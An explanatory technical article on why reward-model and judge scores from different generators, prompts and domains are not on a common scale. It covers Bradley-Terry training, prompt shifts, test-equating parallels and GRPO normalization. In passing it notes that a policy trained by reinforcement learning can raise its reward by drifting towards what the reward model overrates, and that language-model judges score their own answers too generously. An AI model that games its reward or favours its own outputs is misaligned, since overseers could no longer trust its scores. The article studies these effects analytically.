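# Putting reward scores from different generators on a common scale

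## What reward scores measure and what a common scale would be

A reward score is a number that a computer program assigns to a language model's answer to estimate its quality. Developers use these scores to train language models, to choose the best of several answers, and to rank models. Ranking models this way assumes that a score of 3 means the same quality whichever model wrote the answer, but the scoring process doesn't guarantee this.

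A prompt is the request that an answer responds to, the generator is the system that writes the answer, and the scorer is whatever assigns the number. The generator is also called the policy while training is changing it. Two kinds of scorer are widely used. A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. In the usual design, which Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, the model reads the prompt and answer together, and a small linear layer turns its internal state at the last token (a word or word fragment) into the score. A language-model judge is an ordinary language model that receives the prompt, one or more answers, and written instructions for marking them. Lambert reprints an influential set of instructions from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, under which the judge weighs qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, ignores the order and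 length of the answers and the names of the assistants, and then picks one answer or declares a tie. Other judges give marks, for instance on a five-point scale, and evaluators average those marks just as they average reward-model scores.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

Nobody shows a reward model an answer with the label "3.0". The standard training data are pairs: a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which one the annotator preferred. To get from pairs to scores, developers borrow a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every item *i* has a hidden positive strength $p_i$, and that *i* beats *j* with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ lets $r_i$ be any number, positive or negative, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

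$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Each point of lead multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.7, and the unit of a reward score has no other meaning.

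Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for each pair is $-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ is the score of the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, and the correction is stronger in the second case. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, scores of 3.0 and 2.0 represent the same prediction as scores of 103 and 102.

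### What a gap between two averages contains

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that a reward function scores a text without reference to what produced it, so anyone who wants a score for a generator has to construct one. They use the expected score of the generator's answer to a given prompt, which they estimate by averaging the scores of 32 sampled answers. Averaging these estimates over many prompts gives one score per generator.

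That figure has several ingredients. For a generator *g*, write its average score as

$$\bar{s}_g = c + q_g + b_g,$$

where $q_g$ is the average quality of its answers and $b_g$ is the generator offset, the extra score that the scorer gives this generator's answers over equally good answers from others. The constant $c$ collects whatever raises or lowers all generators alike. It includes the effect of the prompts and the scorer's severity, meaning how low it marks in general. For two generators with the same $c$, subtraction leaves

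$$\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B = (q_A - q_B) + (b_A - b_B).$$

Suppose one reward model scores generators A and B on the same prompts, and A averages 3.0 while B averages 2.0. Of the 1.0 gap, let 0.4 be quality and 0.6 leniency towards A. Under the logistic formula, a gap of 1.0 means that people would prefer A's answer 73% of the time, but the quality gap of 0.4 means they would prefer it only 60% of the time. (The formula strictly applies to one pair of answers at a time, and averaging over pairs with different gaps usually pulls the figure somewhat towards 50%.) The ranking is still correct here, because A is the better generator. If B were better by 0.4 instead, the same leniency would still put A ahead by 0.2.

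We cannot tell from the two averages which case holds. A gap of 1.0 could be a 0.4 and 0.6 split between quality and leniency, or it could equally come entirely from quality.

An explicit version of this decomposition comes from work on judges rather than reward models. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models score their own answers too generously. Its regression models a judge's score as the sum of a general level for that judge, a slope multiplied by an outside measure of quality (the mean score from three human raters), an extra amount if the judge wrote the answer, and a separate amount if another model of the same family did. The regression also includes an adjustment for the aspect being assessed, such as completeness or conciseness, and an error term.

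The slope is needed because one point on the judge's scale may not equal one point on the human scale. In the example of A and B, the 0.4 of quality is in the reward's unit. If the scorer's slope were 0.8, that 0.4 would correspond to half a point on the human scale.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues simulate a judge with that slope and a self-bias of 0.25. When its own answer and a competitor's both have a quality of 0.5, the judge gives itself 0.65 and the competitor 0.40. They then hold the bias fixed and vary the quality of the judge's own answers. If those answers are worse than the competitor's, the bias offsets part of the difference and the average scores look deceptively similar. If they are better, the gap between the averages is much larger than the bias, and anyone who attributed the whole gap to bias would overstate it. The gap equals the bias only when the two sets of answers are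 equally good, and establishing that requires an outside measure of quality.

The outside measure also settles what "quality" means. If human raters like A's style, credit for that style counts as quality, and only the credit beyond what they would give is leniency. Nor is the measure free of noise. All three raters in *Play Favorites* agreed on 81% of marks, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, averaged 0.28. (Alpha behaves badly when most marks are alike, so the truth is probably kinder than 0.28 suggests.)

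When human marks are missing, some evaluators use a panel of judges instead. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven vision-language models, which take images as well as text, graded their own and one another's conversations. The average mark ran from .404 with the harshest judge to .720 with the most lenient. That spread of .32 was close to the .30 spread across the models being graded, so a score depended about as much on the judge as on the model. This difference in severity does no harm as long as the same judge marks every model. To isolate favouritism, *Composition, Not Conversation* subtracts each judge's mean and each model's mean from the table of marks, adds back the overall mean, and examines the remainder. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to AI agents, uses a similar method for judges that are also contestants. It takes the gap between a judge's score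 for itself and its scores for the rest, then subtracts the same gap as scored by the judge's peers.

The subtraction works on A and B if the panel is neutral. If a second judge puts A ahead by 0.4, in the same unit, the subtraction recovers the first judge's leniency of 0.6 towards A exactly. But if the second judge is also lenient towards A, by 0.2, it scores the gap at 0.6, and the estimate of the first judge's leniency shrinks to 0.4. The subtraction counts any leniency the whole panel shares as quality. The leniency of 0.6 is an invented figure, but *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found reward models that over-score certain generators relative to human votes.

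### Three comparisons

The constant $c$ cancels only when the same scorer rates both sides on the same prompts. Whether this holds depends on what is being compared, and one experiment includes all the usual cases. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained five small language models, from 70 to 410 million parameters, on three bodies of text: children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example texts, and then reinforcement learning against a reward model.

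**Between generators or training stages.** On the stories, the 410-million-parameter model averaged −4.28 after fine-tuning and −2.92 after reinforcement learning. The same reward model scored both stages, so $c$ cancels and the gain of 1.36 combines quality and leniency. Haque and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 2.10 from 200 held-out prompts, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gain but doesn't separate quality from leniency. The 250 steps of reinforcement learning trained the model to raise its score from this same reward model, and a policy can do that by writing better stories or by drifting towards whatever the reward model overrates.

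An answer key makes it possible to check how closely rewards track accuracy, though most open-ended writing has none. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged whether each of the 25,600 answers in a training run was correct and compared this with the reward, an estimated probability of correctness. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, so differences in average reward between stages of that run matched differences in accuracy to within about 0.02.

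**Between model sizes.** Each model had its own reward model, built from its own fine-tuned version, and each reward model had its own baseline. Haque and colleagues warn that absolute scores are not comparable across the rows of that table. After fine-tuning, the 70-million model averaged +6.61 on the stories, almost eleven points above the 410-million model. Applied to that gap, the logistic formula would predict that readers prefer the smaller model's stories more than 99.99% of the time. But the smaller model's perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 51.4, against 6.5 for the larger one. Haque and colleagues use a shared reward model when they compare their models with publicly available ones.

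Even the shared comparison calls for some caution, because their 135-million and 360-million-parameter models have exactly the same scores in it as in the separate one. This suggests that models share a scorer within each size class but not across the two. If so, the scorer in each class is also derived from one of the models being compared.

A scorer that really is common to all sizes removes the difference in level but not the offsets. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of world models for robots and other embodied agents, applies one reward model to every generator and notes that this does not imply the reward model is equally accurate on each.

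**Between domains.** Here the prompts differ, so $c$ differs even with a single scorer. Hasanaliyev and colleagues stress that reward models learn to rank answers to the same prompt. That training doesn't tie the level of scores on a coding question to the level on a request for a story. Often the scorer differs as well. The 360-million model of Haque and colleagues averaged +1.69 on stories, +2.36 on news and +2.71 on Wikipedia, but each average came from a separate reward model, so they don't show that it writes encyclopedia entries best. (Its perplexities of 5.3, 12.7 and 16.7 give the opposite order, but they aren't comparable either, since simple stories are easier to predict.) Comparison is harder still when one domain has an automatic check that returns 0 or 1 and another has a learned reward with no fixed range. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) covers five reward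 systems of such different kinds and rules out comparing their raw values directly.

### The parallel with examinations

Schools and armies faced these problems long before language models existed. In *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, Moses (2025) traces attempts to control for the influence of different topics and examiners back to Horace Mann's work on oral examinations in 1845. In the First World War, the US Army gave recruits an intelligence test, the Army Alpha, in several versions to prevent cheating. Its makers had to check that the versions were equally hard, because a recruit's result could depend on which version he took as well as on his ability.

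In testing, a form is a version of a test with its own questions and difficulty. The generator corresponds to the examinee, the prompt to the question, a set of prompts to a form, and the scorer to the rater who marks an essay. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) already treats judges as raters. It applies a rater model from educational measurement to seventeen language-model judges of summaries, and splits their marks into the quality of the summary, the severity of the judge, how severely judges mark each dimension, and the thresholds between adjacent marks.

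Four terms from testing carry over.

- **Linking** is any method that relates scores on one scale to scores on another.
- **Equating** is the strictest form of linking, after which scores from two forms are interchangeable for any purpose; a National Academies report reserves the word for forms built to one blueprint.
- An **anchor** is material common to two sets of scores, which makes it possible to link them.
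- **Differential item functioning**, or DIF, is a difference in expected score between groups that are equal on the quality being measured.

The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* describes anchors as questions that appear on both forms. Examinees who take both forms can also serve as anchors, and language models suit that role unusually well because, unlike people, they can take every form. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the same models' performance on separate subsets of benchmarks with right-or-wrong questions to put all the questions on one difficulty scale.

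When the issue is how hard the prompts are, the generator is the examinee. To apply DIF to leniency, analysts instead treat each answer as an examinee and its generator as the group it belongs to, much as a pupil belongs to a school. They compare answers that are equal on a matching variable, the measure of quality used to judge which answers are equally good. In the example, the expected difference in score between two such answers, one from A and one from B, is 0.6, and that difference is DIF. NCME uses DIF for a single question and "differential test functioning" when the whole score is affected. The second term is arguably a better fit for a scorer that gives one overall number.

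On a common scale, equal scores would mean equal quality, whoever wrote the answer and whatever the prompt. A and B would score 2.4 and 2.0, or any other two values with the same difference. Equating alone does not produce such a scale, because it corrects only for differences between forms, which are in $c$, and the 0.6 is in the offsets, which are differences between examinees. Treating A's and B's scores as two forms and shifting them to the same average would remove the leniency, but it would also remove the 0.4 difference in real quality.

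## What preference training leaves undetermined, and which uses are affected

The Bradley-Terry loss can't correct a reward model whose scores run too high on one prompt compared with another.

### A free constant for every prompt

Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $c(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone. Adding it gives a second reward function, $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. For two answers to the same prompt,

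$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2)=r(x,y_1)+c(x)-r(x,y_2)-c(x)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

The loss on a pair depends only on this difference, so $r$ and $r'$ have the same loss on every pair and on the whole dataset. They also have the same pairwise accuracy, which is the fraction of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher score, because it depends only on the sign of the difference. These signs also determine the ranking of answers to one prompt, so $r$ and $r'$ rank them identically. The constant $c(x)$ is called a prompt shift.

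Suppose two answers to prompt 1 score 2 and 1, two answers to prompt 2 score −1 and −2, and annotators preferred the higher-scoring answer both times. Each pair has a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31, for a total loss of 0.63. Subtracting 5 from both scores on prompt 1 makes them −3 and −4 but leaves the margins and total loss unchanged. However, a developer who wants the best two of the four answers for a training set would select both answers to prompt 1 using the original scores, and both answers to prompt 2 using the shifted scores. The preference data provide no basis for favouring either selection.

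*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, describes this gap as a well-known under-specification. The paper also proves that a prompt shift leaves the best policy unchanged when training maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy (a fixed generator used for comparison). This is because, on each prompt, $c(x)$ adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy outputs. A large shift can still make the training signal noisier.

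A domain is a set of prompts, so the proof also applies to domains. Let $c(x)$ be 5 for coding prompts and 0 for all others. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward raises the average score on code by five points relative to stories without changing the loss. The loss therefore does not determine the gap between two domains' average scores.

### Pairs from a single generator

Preference training can also leave the offset between two generators' scores undetermined when both answers in every pair come from the same generator. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes this as the standard setting, in which annotators compare two answers sampled from the model that developers want to improve. Suppose a dataset contains such pairs from generators A and B, and all of A's answers but none of B's share a recognizable style, such as a stock opening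 line. Adding 0.6 to the score of every answer in that style raises both scores in each of A's pairs and leaves B's scores unchanged. The score difference within every pair stays the same, so the loss can't penalize the offset.

Preference training leaves the reward for a feature undetermined only if all of generator A's answers share that feature. If half of them use bullet points, some of A's pairs will compare a bulleted answer with a plain one, and any bonus the reward model gives for bullets has to fit the annotators' choices in those pairs.

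Pairs that mix generators constrain the offset. Suppose people split evenly between an answer from A and one from B, and the reward model scores A's answer 0.6 higher. It then predicts that 65% of people prefer A's answer, and its average loss on such pairs is 0.74, compared with 0.69 if the scores were equal. Training therefore reduces the offset, but only to the level that matches the annotators' preferences, so if they like A's opening line, the bonus for it remains.

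The constraint also covers only generators that appear in the pairs. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore test unseen generators separately in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They train reward models on answers from 17 models and check how they rank answers from four others. They compare these rankings with those of ArmoRM, an existing reward model that stands in for human judgment, so the test can't detect any leniency that ArmoRM shares with the reward models under test.

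### Why the comparisons must connect

Both cases follow from a general rule. The comparisons form a graph, with a dot for every item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. If the dots fall into two groups with no line between them, adding 5 to every score in one group doesn't change the score difference between any two compared items. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) gives the classical result, dating back to Ford in 1957, that comparisons determine Bradley-Terry scores, up to one overall constant, if and only if the graph is connected. More data within the groups won't help. As *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) puts it, "no amount of data" can rank two items in different groups.

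A finite dataset has to meet a stricter condition. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that there must be a chain of wins from every item to every other item. Without this, one group of items could win every comparison with the rest. The loss would then keep falling as the gap between the two groups' scores widened, and the best-fitting gap would be infinite. When the condition is met, a convention such as "the scores sum to zero" leaves exactly one best fit.

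Public chatbot arenas, where people vote between two models' answers, satisfy the rule easily. The items there are the models, and Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model on average. In reward-model training, the items are individual answers, and each typically appears in only one pair. With 50,000 prompts and one pair for each, the graph has 50,000 disconnected parts. The same rule applies to generators. If some pairs compare A with B and others compare B with C, the offset between A and C is also determined, provided that each generator's offset is the same on all prompts.

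Hong and colleagues describe a reward model as a separate Bradley-Terry model for each prompt, with one set of parameters shared across prompts. In practice, these shared parameters connect the scores for different prompts. Suppose the score is linear, $w\cdot u(x)+v\cdot z(x,y)$, where $u$ holds features of the prompt and $z$ holds features of the answer in its context. The first term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the training pairs carry no information about $w$. They do carry information about $v$, which also affects the overall level of a prompt's scores. If a reward model has learned from pairs that broken code is worse than working code, it will probably give low scores to all four answers to a prompt when all four are broken. The level can therefore reflect quality even though the loss doesn't require it to.

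Some methods set the reward level for each prompt by convention. The reward $r$ implied by *Direct Preference Optimization* is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the trained policy's probability of the answer divided by the reference policy's, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. Since probabilities sum to one, $e^{r/\beta}$ averages exactly 1 over the reference policy's answers to each prompt. By this measure, the level is the same whether the reference policy answers a prompt well or badly.

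Hong and colleagues add a penalty equal to the square of the average score in each training batch, mainly to curb extreme scores. With randomly drawn batches of $B$ pairs, the expected penalty is the square of the overall mean plus $1/B$ times the variance of the pairs' mean scores. The penalty therefore pulls every prompt's level gently towards zero. In the example with four answers, it would favour scores of 0.5 and −0.5 on both prompts, even if one prompt had better answers than the other.

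### Prompt levels in existing scorers

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) is the most direct empirical study of whether the levels of existing scorers are arbitrary. It starts with the between-prompt share, the fraction of score variance that lies between prompts rather than among answers to the same prompt. This share is 0.9 in the four-answer example, and subtracting 3 from every score for prompt 1 would bring it to zero without changing the training loss.

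This share was compared with the share for human helpfulness ratings of the same answers. On HelpSteer2, a public set of ratings with two answers per prompt, the human share was −0.01 (the estimator can fall slightly below zero), while six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had shares between 0.34 and 0.64. On the older HelpSteer set, with four answers per prompt, the human share was 0.26, and eighteen released scorers had shares between 0.45 and 0.65. Two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, had shares of 0.60 and 0.55 on HelpSteer. Noise in the ratings lowers the human share on HelpSteer because only one person rated each answer. Correcting for this noise gives a human share between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of a single rater. On HelpSteer2 the correction changes almost nothing.

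Reward scores depend more on the prompt than human ratings do, at least on HelpSteer2. Some of this dependence looks like distortion. On single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, all seventeen released scorers in the comparison gave lower average scores to answers to the longer half of the prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings differed by only 0.05 between the two halves, which could be due to chance.

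The levels are still of some use. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled the 1,512 answers to 378 HelpSteer prompts, kept the 454 (30%) with the highest scores, and looked up their human ratings. Selecting by raw scores from each of the six reward models gave an average helpfulness between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. Random selection would give 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73.

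The next step removed the prompt levels by subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of twelve fresh answers written by two small language models. Every within-prompt ranking stayed the same, but the helpfulness of the selected set fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The answers that entered the selection had average ratings between 2.65 and 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those that dropped out. Selections based on the two Claude judges' scores also became less helpful. On IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer follows its instructions, the pass rate of the selected answers fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. The effect was smaller on a set of news summaries, where one reward model showed no loss.

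Oddly, the two largest drops on HelpSteer came from reward models trained on pairs, whose loss function doesn't constrain the level. Their levels must have carried information that training on pairs didn't require, which fits the account of shared parameters. Another result supports this reading. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, scores still clustered strongly by the original prompt, presumably because answers to the same question resemble one another. But the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating, which had been 0.40 to 0.58 on HelpSteer, fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The clustering itself was therefore mostly uninformative, and the useful information in the levels came from how well the answers suited their prompts.

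The benefit probably depends on average human ratings differing between prompts. On HelpSteer2, where they barely differ, subtracting each prompt's average score slightly raised the overall correlation with human ratings for four of the six reward models. It is also unclear whether better selection leads to better trained models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned a small model on data filtered by raw scores and, separately, on data filtered after the subtraction. Of the answers that appeared in either set, only 30% appeared in both, yet the resulting models did equally well. The judges were often inconsistent when the order of the answers changed, so they could have missed a modest difference.

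### Fixing the level with ratings

Absolute ratings remove the freedom because each rating refers to a scale that all prompts share. If a reward model learns by minimizing the squared error between its scores $r_j$ and ratings $h_j$, the loss over $n$ answers to one prompt splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j-h_j)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\big[(r_j-\bar r)-(h_j-\bar h)\big]^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2.$$

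A prompt shift leaves the sum on the right unchanged and changes only the last term. In the example, if the ratings had matched the original scores exactly, subtracting 5 from prompt 1's scores would have raised its loss from 0 to 25.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to test whether the last term matters. They trained three versions of a reward model on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts: one with the correct average ratings, one with the averages shuffled among prompts, and one without the last term. They trained each version five times, with matching starting weights and data order. On 1,123 new prompts, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with correct averages selected answers with a mean helpfulness of 3.345, compared with 3.234 for shuffled averages and 3.226 without the last term. The pattern held in every matched run and in a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

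The version without averages ranked answers to the same prompt best of the three, with a pairwise accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 75.3% for the version with correct averages. Developers usually choose reward models by this kind of accuracy, and doing so here would have meant choosing the version that selected the worst pool.

They also trained models on HelpSteer2 pairs. A regression model selected answers that averaged 3.222 on HelpSteer, while a Bradley-Terry model selected answers that averaged 3.042. This comparison is less controlled, because the two models differ in their whole loss function, not only in how they treat prompt averages.

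Ratings fix the level only to the extent that raters apply the same standard to every prompt. If raters mark each answer relative to what the prompt made possible, a poor answer to a very hard question may get the same mark as a good answer to an easy one. The near-zero human share on HelpSteer2 could mean that its answers were equally good across prompts, or that its raters marked in this relative way. HelpSteer2 also differs from HelpSteer in its answers and rating procedure, and the data can't separate these explanations.

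*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from users instead. A language model reads what a user wrote after receiving an answer and assigns one of five levels of satisfaction, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Peng and colleagues discard answers at the neutral middle level and train their reward model on the remaining 186,000 labels, without pairs. The model's score is the expected level. It predicts whether users will react well or badly across different conversations much better than conventional reward models do. On the HelpSteer pool, though, the answers it selected had an average helpfulness of 3.24, within the range of the six other models, so training for comparability gave no visible advantage there. Perhaps the prompts whose answers tend to satisfy users differ from those whose answers annotators tend to rate highly.

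### The case for comparing answers to different prompts

Annotators could also compare answers to different prompts, which would link the scores for those prompts directly. Sun and colleagues argue for this, mainly on the grounds of label accuracy. In their model, an annotator picks the better answer with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in quality and $\beta$ is the annotator's reliability. Two answers from one generator to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators make many mistakes. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, only 67.5% of labels are correct when $\beta s=1$, and 77.8% when $\beta s=2$.

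When two responses answer different prompts, the gap in their quality includes the difference between the prompts' average quality as well as the variation among answers to each prompt. Sun and colleagues prove that the average gap is therefore at least as large as it is for two answers to the same prompt, and that labels are at least as accurate on average. The proof covers any single-peaked, symmetric distribution of quality, provided that label accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

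Sun and colleagues tested training on cross-prompt pairs with six generators and two datasets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Each reward model trained on 40,000 labelled pairs and then picked the best of 500 answers to each test prompt. Training on cross-prompt pairs gave better picks than training on same-prompt pairs. This is a little surprising, since picking the best answer to one prompt doesn't depend on the prompt's overall score level. The gain was largest when the two answers to each prompt were close in quality. When the best and worst of ten answers were paired instead, cross-prompt pairs had little advantage but did no clear harm. Randomly sampled pairs had quality gaps about as small as the deliberately close ones, which suggests that ordinary datasets would benefit.

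The annotators in these experiments, however, were existing reward models. If such a model learned from same-prompt pairs, its score level for each prompt is unconstrained, and its cross-prompt labels carry those levels into the new reward model. The best-of-500 test can't reveal this, because it compares answers within a prompt. Human annotators may have no stable opinion on whether a good sonnet is better than a good bug fix, whereas the simulation assumes that the reliability of a label depends only on the gap between the two scores. The experiments make a decent case that cross-prompt pairs improve rankings, but they don't test whether such pairs put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

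Cross-prompt pairs do not constrain generator offsets when every answer comes from one generator. Pairing answers at random in a dataset with several generators would connect both the prompts and the generators.

### Which uses each distortion affects

The unit of the scores can vary, as well as the level and the offset. The Bradley-Terry loss constrains the unit, because doubling every score changes the predicted preferences, but the resulting unit depends on how consistently people choose. In the annotation model of Sun and colleagues, a Bradley-Terry reward model recovers $\beta\Delta$ rather than $\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality and $\beta$ is the annotators' reliability. If $\beta$ is twice as large for code as for stories, the same difference in quality produces twice the difference in reward on code.

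Fixed thresholds are sensitive to all of this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off for each of the six reward models that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer. The same cut-offs kept 26% to 35% of answers in the other half, but 46% to 60% of answers in HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Part of that increase may be because HelpSteer2 has a larger share of good answers, since the answers that passed there had ratings about as high as those that passed on HelpSteer.

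Prompt shifts can change a leaderboard's ranking unless every generator answers the same prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by giving each of five generators a different subset of a prompt collection, in twenty random assignments. For four of the twelve reward models they tried, the ranking by average score always matched the ranking on the full collection. For the worst reward model, it differed in twelve of the twenty assignments.

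In the table below, a generator offset is a constant added to the score of every answer from one generator. A change of unit multiplies scores by a positive factor, which may vary by prompt but is the same for all answers to a given prompt.

| Use | Prompt shift | Generator offset | Change of unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* within a prompt | No effect | No effect with one generator; can change the winner with several | No effect |
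| Group-relative training, which subtracts the average score of a policy's answers to the same prompt | Cancels | Cancels, because one policy writes the whole group; a bonus for a style that only some answers have remains | Gives some prompts more weight, unless training also divides by the group's spread |
| Labelling preference pairs from mixed generators | No effect | Can reverse labels | No effect on labels; changes margins |
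| Pooled data filtering | Changes which answers remain | Changes which answers remain if the pool mixes generators | No effect if the factor is the same everywhere; otherwise changes which answers remain |
| Fixed thresholds | Changes which answers pass | Changes which answers pass | Changes which answers pass, even with one factor everywhere |
| Average-reward leaderboards on shared prompts | Cancels | Enters the gap in full | One factor everywhere rescales the gaps; varying factors can change the order |
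| Comparisons between domains | Enters the gap in full | Cancels only for one generator with the same offset in both domains | Can change the size and direction of the gap |

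## Normalizing scores by centring, standardizing or ranking

Developers usually adjust reward scores before using them, by subtracting an average, dividing by a measure of spread, or replacing each score with its rank among other scores. These adjustments are easy to make because they require only more scores. The answers used to calculate the average, spread or ranking determine what each adjustment removes.

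### Centring and standardizing

The simplest normalization subtracts one constant. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of preference training, the researchers shifted the finished reward model so that the dataset's reference summaries averaged zero:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\bar r_{\text{ref}}.$$

Centring subtracts the average score of the reference summaries from every score, so a score of 1.2 means 1.2 points above that average. This fixes the overall constant that preference training leaves undetermined, but it doesn't remove shifts that vary between prompts, because it subtracts the same amount for every prompt.

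Subtracting each prompt's average score removes shifts between prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that subtracts the policy's expected score on the prompt. This assumes that the policy answers every prompt equally well, because the subtraction removes real differences between prompts along with arbitrary ones. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted prompt averages from HelpSteer scores, the answers they selected got worse.

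Standardizing also divides by the standard deviation:

$$z(x,y)=\frac{r(x,y)-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from the reward scores of the starting language model's answers, so that the reward model's scale stayed consistent across training.

Normalized scores depend heavily on which answers are used to normalize them. Haque and colleagues gave each size of language model its own reward model. Standardizing each reward model on its own starting model's answers would put both the 70-million and 410-million-parameter starting models at exactly 0, although the smaller one was much worse at predicting text. Centring both reward models on one shared set of reference stories would give them a common zero, but each would still have its own unit and its own tendency to score certain answers too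 leniently.

During reinforcement learning, developers often compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from each batch of answers to reduce noise in the training steps. Each step changes the probability of a sampled answer in proportion to its reward. If every reward is near 100, each step raises the probability of whatever answer the policy sampled, and the difference between 100 and 101 emerges only after many samples. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) explains that subtracting a baseline preserves the order of the answers but changes the variance of these steps. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) standardizes by batch to keep the gradients stable.

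However, batch statistics change with the policy. If the average raw score rises from 1.0 to 2.0 during training, the standardized average is 0 at both points, so it can't show progress. *Dream2Reward* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, avoids this by estimating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ once for each task, before the policy starts learning, and keeping them fixed. It does this for several reward models to make their offsets and scales comparable. Their scores then have the same average and spread on the data used for the estimates, but the same score from two reward models may still reflect different quality.

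### Dividing by the spread of a group

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, takes its average and spread from a much smaller set, namely several answers by one policy to one prompt. For $G$ answers with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, it computes

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

The advantage $A_i$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of answer $i$. Subtracting the mean removes the prompt shift, and the division removes the unit.

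Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. If a program marks eight answers as right (1) or wrong (0) and four are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. If seven are right, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answers get +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a question-level difficulty bias, because questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy gain weight. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division.

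*What Broke & Why* (2026) goes further and describes the formula as giving the strongest signal on prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the lone wrong answer in the seven-to-one group, but not of the group as a whole. The average size of the advantages is 0.66 in that group and 1.0 in the even group, compared with 0.22 and 0.50 without division by the standard deviation. Dividing therefore raises the lopsided group's weight from 44% to 66% of the even group's. This fits the general rule in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update scales with the standard deviation when the division is used and with its square otherwise.

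With learned rewards, the size of a gap can carry information, and dividing by the group's standard deviation discards it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which both end up with advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. When a group has two answers, only the sign of the difference remains, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 3. Noise also matters most when gaps are small. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of the training signal for a prompt, and for a given amount of noise this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

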